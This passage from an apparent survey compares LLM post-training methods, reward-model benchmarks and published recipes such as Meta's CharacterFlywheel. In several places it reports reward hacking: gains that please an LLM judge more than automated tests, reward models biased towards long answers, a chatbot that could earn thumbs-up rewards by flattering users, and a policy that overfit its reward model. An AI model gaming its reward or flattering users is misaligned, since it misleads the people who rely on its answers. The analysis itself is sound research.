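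Scores changed much less on tests with checkable answers. After REINFORCE, the policy's score rose from 82.2 to 82.4 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 80.5 to 83.5 on HumanEval, a test of programming, but fell from 91.6 to 90.9 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. More than half of Arena-Hard's prompts concern coding, so a gain of 29 points on Arena-Hard but only 3 on HumanEval suggests that the answers improved mostly in ways that affect an LLM judge's verdict but not whether code passes automated tests. Some of these improvements, such as clearer explanations, would still help users.

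*DDO-RM* (2026) objects that comparisons of DPO with methods that use a reward model do not give both sides the same information. For a fair test, it proposes comparing methods that share a reward model, a set of prompts and a budget for generating answers. That would show which method makes better use of a reward model, but it leaves out basic DPO. A developer who has only labelled pairs needs a comparison in which the reward model learns from those pairs alone.

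Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) come close to a matched comparison in *RewardBench 2*. They started from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after supervised fine-tuning, which averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. DPO on the Tülu 3 preference data raised this to 60.3. They then ran PPO with 17 reward models, many of them trained on the same data. The best run outperformed DPO, but runs with a reasonably good reward model generally only matched it. These results may slightly overstate PPO's performance, because the researchers reported the best point during each training run.

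In many of these comparisons, the quality of the reward model seems to decide which method does better. Jian and colleagues trained two Qwen policies on the same prompts and used IFEval to test how well they followed instructions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 89.0 |
| DPO | 46.3 | 89.4 |
| GRPO with a Skywork reward model | 46.7 | 89.8 |
| GRPO with PaTaRM | 49.2 | 90.9 |

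With the ready-made Skywork reward model, online training was at most 0.4 points better than DPO. With PaTaRM, it was 2.9 and 1.5 points better. Both reward models were trained on data that DPO did not use, so the methods did not have equal information, but the results show that sampling new answers helps little without a reward model that suits the task.

The size of the policy may matter as well. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares training methods on GSM8K. On a model with 0.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO scored 32.5 per cent, slightly less than the best offline methods, and cost 46 times as much. On a model with 1.5 billion, it scored highest, at 58.0 per cent, against 54.4 for supervised fine-tuning and 49.8 for DPO. The paper's explanation is that the larger model solves enough problems for its own answers to be useful in training.

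The same study tested 20 variants of DPO at the larger size, with five runs each. Only SimPO differed significantly from ordinary DPO. It did worse, although it had clearly beaten DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in the paper that introduced it. After training on GSM8K, the methods' scores on that test spanned 19 points, but their averages on three tests of general reasoning spanned less than half a point. A ranking of methods on one task may therefore not hold for another.

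### What reward model benchmarks predict

RewardBench, which supplied most of the accuracy figures above, is now a poor way to compare the best models. Wang, Zeng and colleagues call it no longer relevant, partly because top models exceed 95 per cent. It also contains clues unrelated to quality. In its mathematics section, for example, chosen and rejected solutions use different formats for their final answers. In some of its hardest chat pairs, GPT-4 decided which answer was better, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's judgements. *HelpSteer2-Preference*'s best model trailed a Skywork model by 11 to 19 points on those pairs, but by 2 points or less on pairs labelled by people.

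The same model scored 94.1 per cent on RewardBench but 70.7 per cent on RM-Bench. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer is longer or more elaborately formatted, it scored 48.0 per cent, slightly below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Most of the 1,865 prompts in RewardBench 2 are new ones from real users. In five of its six sections, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gives 25 per cent. The sixth section has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well there if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and that gap is larger than the differences among the correct answers. The best model that Malik and colleagues list is an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, which scores 84.1 per cent overall but only 66.3 per cent on following precise instructions.

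Malik and colleagues tested whether these scores predict usefulness. They used each of 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. The relationship was much weaker for PPO. Poor reward models produced poor policies, but reward models scoring anywhere from 50 to 69 produced equally good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped, because they were built from a different model than the policy or trained on different prompts.

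Wang, Zeng and colleagues found an even looser connection when they used three Bradley–Terry models to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 policy with REINFORCE.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Policy's Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 62.4% |
| Trained on the English preferences | 79.9% | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| Trained on the multilingual preferences | 82.4% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
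| Best model from *HelpSteer2-Preference* | 70.7% | 66.9% | 80.7% |

The multilingual reward model had the highest RM-Bench score but produced the weakest of the three trained policies. One reason could be that each policy trained on the prompts from its own reward model's dataset, so the multilingual policy had less training on English requests. Another possible reason is that the English reward model was more biased towards long answers. Lengthening the worse answer cut the English model's accuracy on concise good answers from 84.6 to 59.8 per cent, and the multilingual model's from 84.7 to 78.3. If the Arena-Hard judge also favours longer answers, a reward model with the same bias will produce policies that score well there.

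### How published recipes divide the work

Developers often use several of these methods at different stages. Tülu 3, for example, uses DPO before reinforcement learning with program-checked rewards. Nvidia's group trains policies with single-answer Bradley–Terry scores and suggests keeping the slower generative models for small evaluations. QUEST's developers relied on an LLM judge's comparisons for research reports.

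*CharacterFlywheel* is unusually detailed because Meta tested its role-playing chatbots on millions of users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each cycle began with supervised fine-tuning, followed by a short round of DPO on a small set of preference pairs about safety, image generation and general skills. The developers describe the DPO round as a patch for urgent fixes to safety and style. Online reinforcement learning with the single-answer preference model came next and was mainly responsible for making the chatbots engaging. The developers evaluated each version first by its win rates under both preference models, then in week-long trials on randomly selected users.

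In one such trial, the developers compared GRPO with online DPO, using the same starting model and training data. GRPO raised a measure of how often people used the chatbots by 1.5 per cent. The developers think GRPO learns more because it uses the scores of all the sampled answers. Choosing prompts from conversations with the latest model, instead of earlier versions, raised the same measure by 1.6 per cent and a measure of active users' engagement by 10.6 per cent. Fresh prompts therefore helped at least as much as the better algorithm. These are measures of engagement, and an engaging answer isn't necessarily accurate or helpful.

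The arbitrary constant in Bradley–Terry scores also caused a practical problem. To find prompts that the chatbot handled badly, the developers first looked for those with the lowest average scores. But the preference model gave lower scores to long conversations whatever their quality, so this method selected four times too many role-playing and romantic chats. They switched to prompts whose answers varied most in score. Adding the same constant to every answer's score does not change this variation.

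The developers also considered rewarding the chatbot for predicted thumbs-up reactions. Users tend to give these reactions at the end of a conversation, when flattery and goodbyes are common, so the chatbot could earn the reward by flattering users. The developers used the predictions only to help select examples for fine-tuning.

The twelfth version of the policy fitted its reward model too well. A preference model trained on user conversations rated the new answers above the previous version's in 70.7 per cent of comparisons, the highest win rate so far, but a model trained on internal conversations did so in only 43.7 per cent. With real users, the first engagement measure barely changed and the second fell by 2.9 per cent. The developers have since treated a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning sign, and the next three versions improved engagement again.
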